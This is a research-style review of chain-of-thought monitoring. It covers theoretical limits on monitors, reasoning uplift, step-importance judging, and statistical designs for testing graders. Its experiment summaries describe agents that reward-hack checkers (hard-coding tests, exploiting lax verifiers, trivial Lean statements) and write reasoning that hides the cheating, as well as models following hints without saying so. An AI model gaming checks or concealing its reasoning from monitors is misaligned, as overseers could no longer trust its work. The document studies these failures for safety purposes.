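To analyse such cases, Anwar and colleagues ask what a perfect monitor could achieve. As before, X is the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output and Y the label. They assume that the model writes its reasoning after reading the prompt, writes its output after both, and that the label depends only on the prompt and the output:

X → Z, (X, Z) → O, (X, O) → Y.

In this set-up, adding the reasoning to the prompt can raise a perfect monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 · I(Y; Z | X)), the limit described earlier. This is 20 percentage points when I(Y; Z | X) is 0.02 nats. The proof compares the probabilities of the labels with and without the reasoning. A perfect monitor picks the most probable label, so its accuracy can't rise by more than the total change in these probabilities, and Pinsker's inequality limits that total.

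Probabilities add up to one, so any gain for one label is a loss for the others, and a single label can gain at most half of the total change. Adding this to the same proof halves the limit, to 10 points for 0.02 nats.

High accuracy takes far more information. For a yes/no label that is a coin toss given the prompt, Anwar and colleagues calculate that the reasoning must supply at least 0.119 bits for a monitor to reach 70% accuracy, 0.531 bits for 90% and 0.919 bits for 99%. (One bit is about 0.69 nats.)

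The information must also concern the label. Anwar and colleagues divide what the reasoning reveals about the output into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

Only the first part helps to predict the label. For example, if an agent's reasoning determines only which sorting method its program will use, a monitor can predict much of the code from it but not whether the program will cheat.

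A perfect monitor that reads the output is always at least as accurate as a perfect monitor that reads the reasoning. The gap in accuracy is at most √(2 · I(Y; O | X, Z)), and it is large only when the reasoning leaves undecided some detail of the output that affects the label. In one example from the paper, the reasoning describes a correct recursive algorithm, but the program crashes because the code passes a large matrix by value, which the agent decided only when writing the code. In another, the reasoning includes the name of the external library the code will use, so a monitor looking for that library loses little accuracy by not seeing the code.

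Since the label Y depends only on the prompt X and the output O, a perfect monitor given both would gain nothing from the reasoning Z, or I(Y; Z | X, O) = 0. If a real monitor improves when it is also given the reasoning, it does so because of its own limits, such as failing to spot the cheating in the code. The better a monitor becomes at reading code, the less it should gain from the reasoning on this kind of label.

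When the label depends on intent, however, even a perfect monitor might need the reasoning, because the same action can have different labels. For example, an agent may delete a log file because it mistakes the file for a temporary one, or because it wants to remove evidence. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether their analysis applies to properties of the process or of the model itself, such as whether the model is aware of its situation.

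For labels of this kind, the faithfulness of the reasoning also matters, because reasoning can omit something that influenced the model. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier tests in which models frequently followed a hint in the prompt without mentioning it.

### Why a real monitor might do better with the reasoning

A monitor that reads only the reasoning has to predict the output and then judge it. The information gap that Anwar and colleagues describe is a failure at the first step, and their elicitation error is a failure at the second. Suppose an agent writes that it will "return what the checker wants". The monitor has an information gap if it fails to infer that the agent will hard-code the expected results, and makes an elicitation error if it infers this but judges hard-coding acceptable.

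In the formal version, π is the agent's actual distribution over outputs and q is the monitor's estimate of it, while g is the correct way of labelling outputs and v is the monitor's way. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far apart two distributions are. The monitor's total error ε satisfies

ε ≤ E[KL(π(O | X, Z) ‖ q(O | X, Z))] + E[KL(g(Y | X, O) ‖ v(Y | X, O))],

and its accuracy falls short of a perfect reasoning monitor's by at most √(2ε).

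The information gap and elicitation error need different remedies. A developer can reduce the information gap by training the monitor on examples of the agent's reasoning and outputs. Using the agent as its own monitor removes the gap, but the agent may still misjudge what it predicts. To reduce elicitation error, a developer could use a more capable monitor or let it reason for longer. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for now, because current models have little ability to reason in hidden codes. A developer could test this by having a monitor use the agent's reasoning to predict its next action and, separately, judge the real action.

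A monitor that reads the output can skip the first job, which should give it an advantage. But the second job may be harder when the evidence is one suspicious line in a long program than when the agent has described the trick in a sentence. Anwar and colleagues explain this difference in terms of *usable* information, which is how much an input reduces the prediction loss of the best monitor in a limited class, such as language models of a certain size. Processing can increase usable information, though not ordinary information, by making a hidden feature explicit.

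Let U be the usable information in the reasoning or in the output. Let d be how much worse the actual monitor does than the best one in its class. The reasoning monitor's lead over the output monitor, measured in prediction loss, is

(U_reasoning − U_output) + (d_output − d_reasoning).

If the reasoning holds 0.30 of usable information and the output 0.20, and the shortfalls are 0.05 for the reasoning monitor and 0.10 for the output monitor, the reasoning monitor leads by 0.15. Anwar and colleagues state a stricter condition, that the reasoning's advantage in usable information must exceed the *sum* of the two shortfalls. Their proof uses the difference between the shortfalls, so a reasoning monitor can outperform an output monitor even when their stated condition isn't met.

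This theoretical argument explains how a reasoning monitor could do better, but Anwar and colleagues did not measure usable information. The monitor in their main experiments received the prompt and the reasoning but not the output.

### Training an agent to write informative reasoning

Those experiments tested whether training can make reasoning more useful to a monitor. Anwar and colleagues gave small Qwen models three tasks, each with a way to cheat:

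- In the coding task, the agent saw two of the three unit tests and could write code that passed only those two.
- In the mathematics task, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer.
- In the formalisation task, the agent translated theorems into the proof language Lean. The checker tested only whether the result compiled, so a trivial statement would pass.

The researchers rewarded some of the agents for making their output predictable from their reasoning. For each prompt, they sampled 16 reasoning traces and calculated

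log π(o | z, x) − log[average of π(o | zₖ, x) over the 16 traces],

where o is the output and z the trace that led to it. If the agent gives its output a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 on average across all 16, the result is log 4, or about 1.39. This works like a swap test on the agent, since it measures how much the output depends on which reasoning came before it. It requires no labels.

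Each cell in the table gives the monitor's accuracy at the end of training, followed by the accuracy of always giving the more common verdict. The second figure is approximate because it is calculated from the share of outputs that cheated, and that share counts only cheats that passed the task's checker.

| Reward during training | Coding | Mathematics | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 92.5% / 95.7% | 31.9% / 99.1% | 16.0% / 85.1% |
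| Task and the monitor's approval | 28.5% / 72.0% | 6.4% / 96.9% | 0.8% / 98.4% |
| Task, approval and informative reasoning | 88.9% / 88.1% | 94.3% / 98.7% | 51.2% / 74.3% |

Nobody penalised the agents in the first row for their reasoning, but the mathematics agent still learned to write correct-looking steps and then give an answer that exploited the checker. The monitor missed most of the cheating. Reasoning can therefore become uninformative even without pressure to hide things.

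Anwar and colleagues conclude from the last row that rewarding informative reasoning keeps the monitor accurate. On the coding task, the monitor's accuracy rose from 28.5% to 88.9%. But the share of outputs that involved cheating fell from 72.0% to 11.9%, so the accuracy of a monitor that never flagged anything would have risen from 28.0% to 88.1%. In eight of the nine cells, the monitor was less accurate than if it had always given the more common verdict, and in the ninth it was more accurate by less than a percentage point. These accuracy figures are weak evidence that the monitor got more information from the reasoning.

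The evidence that the reasoning improved is better. GPT-5.4 mini rated how completely the reasoning explained the answer, on a scale from 0 to 4. Compared with the second row, the reward for informative reasoning raised this rating from 1.67 to 2.60 on coding and from 0.97 to 2.47 on formalisation, but barely changed it on mathematics. The fall in cheating is also valuable, whatever the monitor did.

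### Reasoning that copies the output

An agent could easily earn this reward by copying its output into its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues compared the agents with others trained on the true goal of each task. On the coding task, the reasoning never contained the complete output. On mathematics, 76% of the traces contained it, compared with 84% for the agents trained on the true goal. Both rates are high because people and models commonly state an answer at the end of a derivation. Formalisation was the exception, with the complete output in 53% of the traces, compared with none for the agents trained on the true goal.

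The copying in that task looks more like drafting than cheating. The copied text typically began a little over halfway through the reasoning and ended about four fifths of the way through. The agent also corrected itself in 4.8% of the traces, compared with 0.5% for the agent trained on the true goal.

The researchers then deleted all the copied passages and ran the monitor again. Its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 87.1% on coding and from 99.4% to 99.0% on mathematics, and rose from 51.2% to 51.6% on formalisation. They concluded that copying does not explain the monitor's performance. But deleting text would also make little difference to a monitor that rarely flagged anything, and such a monitor would have scored about as well on coding and mathematics. Comparing the share of cheating the monitor caught before and after the deletions would be a stronger test.

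In another check, the researchers trained the larger model GPT-OSS-120B on science questions and told it that the evaluator rewarded reasoning from which the answer could be predicted. The share of traces with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, while the estimated information rose only from 0.051 to 0.064. Repeating an answer adds little to this estimate if the other traces for the same question also predict that answer.

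Copying also makes it harder to compare monitors shown reasoning, actions or both. A monitor shown only the reasoning still sees the output if the reasoning contains it, as it did in most of the mathematics traces. A high score for that monitor therefore doesn't show how much the rest of the reasoning contributed.

### Three monitors on the same responses

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* reports scores for all three kinds of monitor. A looped model passes its internal state through the same layers several times for each token, so it can do more computation without writing more text. Each question contained a hint. In five tasks, the hint was the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it was a condition the model should take into account, such as a user's preference for a predictable morning. The monitor had to judge whether the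 model had used the hint.

The study's "monitorability score" takes some unpacking. Let a be the model's success rate with the hint and b its success rate without it. At least a share (a − b)/a of the successes with the hint must be due to the hint. If the monitor flags a share f of those successes, the score is

min(f · a/(a − b), 1).

If the hint raises the success rate from 25% to 100%, the monitor should flag at least 75% of the successes. A monitor that flags half of the successes scores 0.67. One that flags every response scores 1, so the measure does not penalise false alarms. A higher score can mean that the monitor recognises the hint's influence better, or just that it flags more responses.

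The table gives the scores for Ouro-2.6B, a looped model, at its usual depth and with no instruction to conceal the hint. The averages for the two groups of tasks are calculated from the study's figures for each task.

| Type of hint | Actions only | Reasoning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer (five tasks) | 5.7% | 55.8% | 59.6% |
| Extra condition (three tasks) | 86.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
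| All eight tasks | 35.9% | 72.2% | 74.7% |

The "action" here is the final answer, including any explanation that comes with it. (One passage in the paper describes the action-only monitor as also receiving the reasoning, but this is apparently a slip, since the appendix explains that monitor's results by what the final answers contain.)

The overall uplift of 39 points combines two different results. When the hint was a condition, adding the reasoning gained only 14 points, because the model usually explained in its final answer how it had applied the condition. When the hint was the correct answer, the gain was 54 points. In that case, the final answer can be identical whether the model solved the problem or took the user's guess, so the output does not determine the label. Anwar and colleagues' assumption fails here, and even a perfect monitor could need the reasoning. The 54-point gain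 therefore doesn't show that the monitor was bad at reading answers.

The uplift from adding reasoning can also grow without any improvement in the reasoning. When the researchers doubled the number of loops in the smaller model, Ouro-1.4B, the action-only score on the preference task fell from 46.2% to 2.6%, while the scores with reasoning alone and with both stayed at 100%. The uplift thus rose from 54 to 97 points only because the final answers had become less informative. In one example, the answer shrank from 156 tokens, including an explanation, to a single letter.

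The study's second comparison covered one looped model and six ordinary ones. Adding the final answer to the reasoning lowered the published average score for six of the seven. One of those six drops, for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, is doubtful, because the model's score on a legal task falls from 100% to 34.91%, exactly its score on the science task. This looks like a copying error, and without it the average would probably not have fallen. For the looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, the score fell from 81.4% to 75.2%, with drops of 5 to 14 points on all five tasks where the hint was the correct answer.

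The monitor may have treated a neat, self-contained explanation in the final answer as evidence that the model had worked independently. It may also have required stronger evidence before flagging, which would lower this score even where the stricter standard was justified. Either way, the final answer must have affected the monitor's verdicts, since they could not otherwise have changed so consistently.

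### Judging which steps mattered

The monitor in that study inferred from the text that a hint had influenced the answer. Du and colleagues tested whether judges can tell from the text which steps of the reasoning had an influence. They measured the real influence of each step by having the model continue 50 times from each point in its reasoning. The value of a point is the chance that the model will reach its original final answer from there, and the step's importance is the change in value that it brings:

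importance = value after the step − value before the step.

Monte Carlo labels for process reward models are based on similar continuations, but they measure how often the model reaches the correct answer. Du and colleagues mainly counted how often it reached its own answer again, correct or not.

In one geometry solution, the model wrote twice that it might have made a mistake, and the two sentences look almost equally important to a reader. One had no effect on the final answer. The other led the model to find a sign error and raised the chance of its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

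Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed the value by more than 10 points. Only 1.8% of the steps in Qwen3-1.7B's solutions to mathematics problems were consequential. They then asked four Qwen models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to rate the importance of every step, and also trained versions of these models for the task.

The main measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.02 for a random one. Because the importance labels are themselves estimates, even a perfect judge would score only about 0.5 to 0.6. The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of this ceiling. The trained judges did better, but mainly on solutions with wrong answers:

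| Final answer | Trained judges' score | Share of top-ranked steps that were consequential |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.28–0.30 | 55–60% |
| Right | 0.065–0.10 | 8–16% |

The last column covers the 0.5% of steps that each judge ranked highest. Part of the difference may come from an easy clue in solutions with wrong answers, where the consequential step was often the one that stated the answer, as if the model had reached it only at the end. For right answers, the judges had to find the step where the model made progress, and they usually couldn't. Larger judges might do better, although size made little difference among the trained judges.

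The measure can assign zero importance to a logically necessary step, because the model was already certain to write that step or an equivalent one. The results also matter more for monitors meant to establish *why* a model acted as it did than for monitors that only detect whether code cheats, which don't have to identify the sentence that led to the cheating.

In another experiment, Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 personal stories in which most readers thought the author was in the wrong, and added a hint that the author was not. The share of its answers that agreed with the hint rose from 37% to 95%, but the share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. The hint had usually settled the answer before the reasoning began, so even the steps that mentioned it changed little. A monitor that read such a step could correctly conclude that the hint had influenced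 the model, but would be wrong to think it had done so through that step.

### Uplift as a public disclosure

Davies and Bearman propose that developers publish the uplift from reasoning along with four other indicators: outside access to the reasoning and to details of the model's architecture, the readability of the reasoning, its faithfulness, and the monitor's detection rate. They chose these from 21 candidates, which they scored for qualities such as informativeness and ease of reporting. Uplift received the same score as computation per reasoning token, but they preferred uplift because it directly measures what the reasoning adds.

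Under the proposal, developers would report all three scores on a standard set of scenarios, including at least one with biased reasoning that could mislead the monitor. They would report gains and losses for each scenario as well as one overall figure. The looped-model results support reporting each scenario separately, because an average can hide both a large gain on one kind of task and a loss from adding more input.

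OpenAI was the first developer to report uplift in a standard model release, in its March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. By mid-October 2026, Davies and Bearman judged that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all disclosed it fully. None of the three got a full mark on any of the other four indicators. Anthropic's full mark seems generous, since Davies and Bearman say it compared results with and without reasoning on one evaluation, SHADE-Arena, rather than making the three-way comparison they recommend. The developers use different tasks, conditions and measures, so their figures can't be used to rank them.

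Davies and Bearman point out that a shrinking uplift could mean either that the reasoning has become less useful, which would be a warning, or that monitors have become better at judging actions, which would be good news. In either case, they recommend reconsidering how much effort to spend on preserving readable reasoning. Readers need the separate action-only and full-context scores to tell the two explanations apart. If the action-only score rises while the full-context score holds steady, monitors have probably improved or the actions have become more revealing. If the full-context score falls while the action-only score holds steady, the reasoning has probably become less useful or the monitor has become worse at using it.

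## A test for graders given reasoning and answer

An experimenter can directly measure how much a grader's verdicts depend on the reasoning by combining sound and flawed reasoning with right and wrong answers and comparing how often the grader passes each combination. Uplift does not show how large this dependence is. The design works for reward models and judges, and for monitors if an action replaces the answer.

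### What the verdict should measure

The experimenter first has to decide what a correct verdict is. There are at least three possibilities:

- The grader should pass right answers. Tu and colleagues defined correctness this way, so their ideal judge would pass a right answer whatever reasoning came with it.
- The grader should pass sound reasoning, even if the final answer is wrong.
- The grader should pass solutions in which the answer agrees with the reasoning, whether or not either is correct.

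*PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of about 2,530 solutions to university-level problems in mathematics, science and engineering. Experts gave each solution two labels. The outcome label records whether the final answer is right, and the overall label is positive only if the reasoning is also sound and leads to that answer.

The choice of label makes a large difference. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave the correct overall verdict for 81.6% of the solutions, but for only 45.9% of those with a right answer and a flawed derivation. CompassVerifier, a model built to check final answers, scored 73.3% and 4.7% on the same two measures. The accuracies that Wang and colleagues report for the flawed-derivation group are all multiples of 1/429, so it probably contains 429 solutions, or 17% of the benchmark. A grader that judged every final answer correctly and ignored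 the reasoning would then score about 83% on the overall label, slightly more than GPT-OSS-120B.

The test also needs a definition of "sound". *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) gives examples of evaluators that awarded full marks to solutions with shuffled or missing steps. One evaluator solved the problem again, confirmed the answer and missed the scrambled order. Another noticed that the steps were reversed but excused it. Whether a shuffled solution is flawed when all its statements are true depends on the grading rules, so the experimenter should settle this before collecting verdicts.

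### Crossing the reasoning with the answer

Take the problem of simplifying 16/64 again. One solution divides both numbers by 16 and gets 1/4. Another subtracts 15 from both numbers and gets 1/49. Exchanging the final answers produces two more solutions:

| Reasoning | Answer 1/4 | Answer 1/49 |
|---|---|---|
| Divides both numbers by 16 | Sound, right | Sound, wrong |
| Subtracts 15 from both numbers | Flawed, right | Flawed, wrong |

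Each piece of reasoning appears once with each answer, so a grader can't tell from the answer whether the reasoning is sound. This set varies both the reasoning and the answer, whereas the balanced image pairs changed the image but kept the question fixed.

In the two exchanged solutions, the answer also disagrees with the reasoning, but some flawed solutions reach a right answer that follows from their reasoning. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is invalid but leads to 1/4. A grader that checks only for agreement would pass that solution and reject the subtraction followed by 1/4. To test whether a grader detects unsound reasoning, an experimenter should include both kinds of solution and label separately whether each answer agrees with its reasoning.

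Researchers who study logical inference have a similar problem, because people tend to accept an invalid argument when they believe its conclusion. An example is "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers." *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reports that believable conclusions biased both people and language models when they judged whether arguments were valid. According to *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), later studies found the same bias in models across many other rules of inference. A test must include both invalid arguments with believable conclusions and valid arguments with unbelievable ones to separate the effect of validity from the effect of believability.

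### A grader that mostly follows the answer

The following example is invented. Suppose a grader passes the four kinds of solution at these rates:

| Reasoning | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 95% | 25% |
| Flawed | 85% | 15% |

Changing the answer from wrong to right raises the pass rate by 70 points, whether the reasoning is sound (95 − 25) or flawed (85 − 15). Changing the reasoning from flawed to sound raises it by 10 points, whether the answer is right (95 − 85) or wrong (25 − 15). The interaction, which is the reasoning's effect with a right answer minus its effect with a wrong one, is 10 − 10 = 0.

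Now suppose that a developer uses this grader to detect sound reasoning. In most collections of solutions, sound reasoning usually comes with a right answer and flawed reasoning with a wrong one. If these two matching cells make up 90% of the items, in equal numbers, and the other two cells share the rest equally, the grader's accuracy is

0.45 × 95% + 0.45 × 85% + 0.05 × 25% + 0.05 × 15% = 83%.

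The grader passes 95% of sound solutions with right answers and 25% of sound solutions with wrong answers. It rejects 85% of flawed solutions with wrong answers and 15% of flawed solutions with right answers. If all four kinds of solution are equally common, its accuracy is (95 + 85 + 25 + 15) / 4 = 55%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The grader behaves identically in both tests, but it scores well in the first because the answer there usually indicates whether the reasoning is sound.

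The same pass rates would be respectable for a grader meant to judge only the answer. On the equal set, the grader judges the answer correctly 85% of the time, and the 10-point effect of the reasoning would be a mild fault rather than a sign that it uses the reasoning too little.

### A grader that responds to the match

A second invented grader passes 90% of the solutions in the two matching cells and 10% of the others:

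| Reasoning | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | 10% |
| Flawed | 10% | 90% |

Averaged over sound and flawed reasoning, the grader passes 50% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Averaged over right and wrong answers, it passes 50% of responses with sound reasoning and 50% of those with flawed reasoning. Both average effects are therefore zero, and someone who looked only at them would conclude that the grader ignores both the reasoning and the answer.

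This grader's verdict depends heavily on both the reasoning and the answer. Sound reasoning raises the pass rate by 80 points when the answer is right and lowers it by 80 when the answer is wrong, so the interaction is 160 points. When the solutions are made by swapping final answers, as in the fraction example, the grader is 90% accurate at detecting agreement and 50% accurate at detecting sound reasoning. The code words that Feng and colleagues added to textual inference data worked the same way.

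### Combining two inputs or adding two impressions

The first grader behaves as if it formed one impression of the answer and another of the reasoning and added them up. The second has to compare the two. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, developed a way to tell these apart for models that read text and images. Their method, called empirical multimodally-additive projection, replaces a model's scores with the closest scores that a sum of two separate impressions could produce:

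1. Run the model on every text paired with every image, including pairs that do not belong together.
2. For each text, average the scores over all the images. For each image, average the scores over all the texts.
3. For each original pair, add the text's average to the image's average and subtract the average of all the scores.
4. Compare the accuracy of these new scores with the accuracy of the model's own.

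In Hessel and Lee's worked example with three texts and three images, the first pair has a score of −1.3. The first text's scores average −0.4, the first image's scores average 0.2, and all nine scores average 0.6, so the projected score is −0.4 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8. Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive scores have a smaller squared error from the original scores over all the pairs.

If accuracy falls after projection, the model was getting some of its right answers by combining the inputs. On the balanced image questions of VQA v2, projection lowered the accuracy of LXMERT, a leading model at the time, from 70.3% to 40.5%. On six of seven tasks based on social media posts, it made almost no difference. In one of the six, classifying the sentiment of tweets with pictures, a flexible model scored 80.9% before projection and a simple additive one scored 76.1%. The flexible model still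 scored 80.7% after projection, so its lead must have come from being better at reading the text and picture separately, rather than from combining them.

Four verdicts per question are enough to test a grader on the crossed set, because each question already has two pieces of reasoning and two answers. Pairing every piece of reasoning with every answer in the test set would work less well, because most pairs would be nonsense, such as a geometry proof followed by a date.

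The projection doesn't change the first invented grader's average pass rates. Sound reasoning averages 60%, right answers average 90% and the overall average is 55%, so the projected rate for sound reasoning with a right answer is 60 + 90 − 55 = 95%, which matches the actual rate. The other three cells also stay the same. For the second grader, every average is 50%, so every projected rate is 50 + 50 − 50 = 50%, and its accuracy at detecting agreement falls from 90% to chance.

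However, accuracy can stay the same after projection even when a grader does more than add impressions. Consider a perfect grader for PRIME's overall label, which passes a solution only if the reasoning is sound and the answer right. Its pass rates are 100% in one cell and 0% in the other three, and projection turns these into 75%, 25%, 25% and −25%. If anything above 50% counts as a pass, all four verdicts stay the same, although the interaction is 100 points. Hessel and Lee note that when each input is a single yes/no feature, an additive model can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible rules, all except "the features match" and "the features differ". Experimenters should therefore report the interaction as well as the accuracy after projection.

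The result also depends a little on the scale. Hessel and Lee project a model's raw scores before converting them into probabilities. Converting the first grader's pass rates to log-odds (the logarithm of passes divided by rejections), projecting them and converting them back gives 94%, 87%, 28% and 13%. The rates shift slightly because going from 85% to 95% is a larger step in log-odds than going from 15% to 25%. The second grader's projected rates are 50% on both scales. A small interaction may appear on one scale but not the other, so the experimenter should choose the scale in advance.

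### Blank inputs and leaked answers

The crossed set avoids unfamiliar blank inputs because every item has both reasoning and an answer. To measure uplift as well, an experimenter has to remove the reasoning, and can first train the grader on incomplete examples, as Hase and colleagues recommend. They caution that this may not remove every arbitrary influence on the result. If the grader can't be retrained, replacing the reasoning with neutral filler helps show how much of the change is a reaction to the missing text.

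As in the monitoring experiments, the reasoning may contain the answer. If the reasoning ends with "so the result is 1/4" and the answer field says 1/49, the grader may take the answer from the reasoning, and the test will understate how much the answer matters. Removing one part at a time has the same weakness. Hooker and colleagues point out that when several inputs are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. If only the answer field is removed, a grader could read the answer from the last line of the reasoning and appear not to use answers at all.

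One control is to cut the reasoning before it first states the result. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) uses a similar method for paraphrasing, instructing the model to rewrite everything up to the final answer and then stop. Cutting is not always enough, because a grader can still work out 1/4 from "divide 16 and 64 by 16". The experimenter can have another model guess the answer from the shortened reasoning, then report results separately for items where that model succeeds and items where it fails. In a test of agreement, the reasoning should keep its conclusion so the grader can compare it with the answer.

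### Obvious swaps, length and style

A grader may reject a swapped item just because its parts obviously do not belong together. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) shows that the kind of swap can reverse a conclusion. The researchers gave judges a false reference answer to grade against, which was either random or plausible. Prompting the judges to reason first made them less likely to err with plausible references but more likely to err with random ones. The researchers inspected 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one with a random reference. In all 50, the judge had overruled the reference using its own knowledge.

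The wrong answers and flawed reasoning should therefore come from real attempts at the same question, in the same format as the right ones. A few random swaps are still useful as a separate group. If the grader responds to those but not to the plausible errors, it detects little beyond obvious mismatches.

Flawed reasoning may also differ from sound reasoning in length or style, and judges are sensitive to both. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that, in a test for bias towards longer answers, a model's consistency was 73.86 when it judged immediately and 83.48 when it reasoned first, so reasoning reduced the bias without removing it. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that phrases such as "wait, let me think" significantly influenced verdicts, although they add nothing to an argument.

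Two published prompts can help write flawed reasoning without such marks. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), a model has to answer correctly but give an explanation that is truly wrong, without hinting at the error. In the study of interventions on chains of thought, a model has to write a single wrong step that sounds plausible and copies the style of the steps before it. Someone still has to check that the step is wrong and that the rest of the solution does not repair it.

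Rewriting has side effects of its own. If a model inserts an error into a solution, it may also tidy the prose, and a comparison with the original would mix the two changes. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. They developed the method for qualities such as sentiment and complexity, but it could be adapted to soundness:

1. Have a model rewrite the sound solution so that it contains a flaw.
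2. Have the same model rewrite the flawed version so that it is sound again.
3. Compare the grader's verdicts on the two rewritten versions, not on the original.

Both versions now carry the rewriter's habits, so the effects of those habits should largely cancel out. Paraphrasing the original without changing its meaning is a further check. In experiments by Tu and colleagues, irrelevant statements shifted many judges' verdicts, so some graders will probably react to harmless edits too. If paraphrasing moves the pass rate by eight points, a 10-point effect from the soundness of the reasoning is hard to interpret.

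### Sound reasoning with a wrong answer

Sound reasoning with a wrong answer is the hardest combination to find examples of. In mathematics, a complete and valid derivation proves its result, so the answer can be wrong only if the solver miscopied it, misread the question or left something out, or if the reference answer is wrong. Benchmarks tend to group such cases with other failures. The annotators of *VerifyBench* (2025) marked a response wrong if it derived the correct result but then gave an incorrect final answer. In PRIME, such a solution would get two negative labels, the same as one that was wrong throughout.

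For mathematics, the simplest definition is that every step before the final statement is valid and only the final statement is wrong. Experimenters can create as many of these items as they need by swapping final answers, but every item then has the same kind of error, a last line that contradicts the work before it, which a grader can catch by comparing two lines. Results for this cell may therefore be a poor guide to how the grader would treat a misread question.

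Good reasoning with a wrong answer occurs more naturally in other subjects. A weather forecaster can reason well from the evidence and still be wrong about tomorrow, and a doctor can draw the best conclusion from a misleading test result. For a monitor, the corresponding case might be a harmless plan followed by a harmful action, as when an agent means to delete a temporary file but deletes the only copy of a database.

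If the experimenter can't fill the cell convincingly, they can leave it out and compare sound and flawed reasoning only among right answers. This still measures how much the reasoning matters when the answer is right, the case that concerns developers who want to avoid rewarding miracle steps. But three cells aren't enough to calculate the interaction, so the test would not show whether the reasoning matters equally when the answer is wrong.

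Human annotators may be less likely to notice a bad step if they know the answer is right, so one group should label the reasoning with the final answer hidden and another should label the answer.

### When to train a partial-input baseline

A partial-input baseline is most useful as a check on the test set before the grader has seen any items. If the label is whether the reasoning is sound, a model trained only on the answers should score 50%, because each answer appears with both sound and unsound reasoning. All four items from a question must go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the baseline could recognise a piece of reasoning or an answer from training.

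An experimenter learns little from a baseline trained on the full reasoning, since the reasoning is supposed to reveal whether it is sound. A crude model given only length, punctuation and word counts is more informative. If it predicts the label well, the flawed solutions probably have surface features that a grader could use without following the argument. A score near chance is reassuring, but it does not rule out a pattern that appears only when the parts are combined, as the work on textual inference showed.

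A baseline can also predict the grader's verdicts instead of the true labels. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, did this with a judge that decided whether medical responses met criteria written by clinicians. Their classifier predicted the verdicts better than chance from the text of the criterion alone, without the response. This could mean that the judge was reacting to the wording of the criteria, or just that some criteria are harder to meet.

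Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran a paired test. For each of 493 criteria, another model wrote one response intended to meet it and one intended to violate it. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, changed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of the pairs. The researchers acknowledge that the model writing the responses may not always have followed its instructions, but this result is much more direct evidence about the judge than the classifier's score.

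The first invented grader shows how a baseline of this kind can miss a real effect. On the equal set, someone who knows only whether the answer is right can predict 85% of the grader's verdicts by guessing "pass" for right answers and "reject" for wrong ones. Also knowing whether the reasoning is sound would not improve these predictions, because the reasoning changes the pass rate by 10 points, which is never enough to change the best guess.

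### Paired comparisons

Items in the crossed set can be paired so that both have the same question and answer, but one has sound reasoning and the other has flawed reasoning. Suppose a grader judges 400 such pairs. It passes only the sound version in 60 pairs and only the flawed version in 20, and gives both versions the same verdict in the other 320. The effect of the reasoning on the pass rate is (60 − 20) / 400, or 10 percentage points.

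The standard test for such data is McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs with different verdicts. If b and c are the numbers of pairs that differ in each direction, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c).

The test statistic is 40² / 80 = 20, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. The 320 pairs with equal verdicts contain no information about which version the grader prefers.

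Because opposite changes can cancel out, the experimenter should report b and c separately. The experimenter should also run the grader twice on identical inputs to see how many verdicts change by chance. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends averaging several runs for each item to reduce this noise. In one of his examples, with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. He advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier verdicts, because that changes the behaviour under study.

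Items that share a question are not independent, and treating them as independent can make a result look far more precise than it is. In one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one that assumes independence. Analysis of the crossed set can avoid this error by calculating the effect within each question first, then treating each question as one observation.

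### How many items detect a 10-point effect

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size at the 5% significance level. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) warns that a badly underpowered experiment can't provide useful evidence of a small difference. For paired verdicts, the formula that Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses can be written as

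N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²,

where N is the number of pairs, δ is the effect and d is the share of pairs with different verdicts. For an effect of 10 points (δ = 0.1), it gives these numbers:

| Pairs with different verdicts | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% (all in the same direction) | 71 |
| 20% | 150 |
| 30% | 228 |
| 50% | 385 |

The first figure is optimistic because only about seven verdicts would differ, and the formula is only a rough approximation for such small counts. The other rows show why the number of items alone is a poor guide to a study's precision. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes this point about two methods for answering questions about videos. On the same number of questions, a 3.0-point gain from one method was more informative than a 3.5-point gain from the other, because the method with the smaller gain changed fewer answers.

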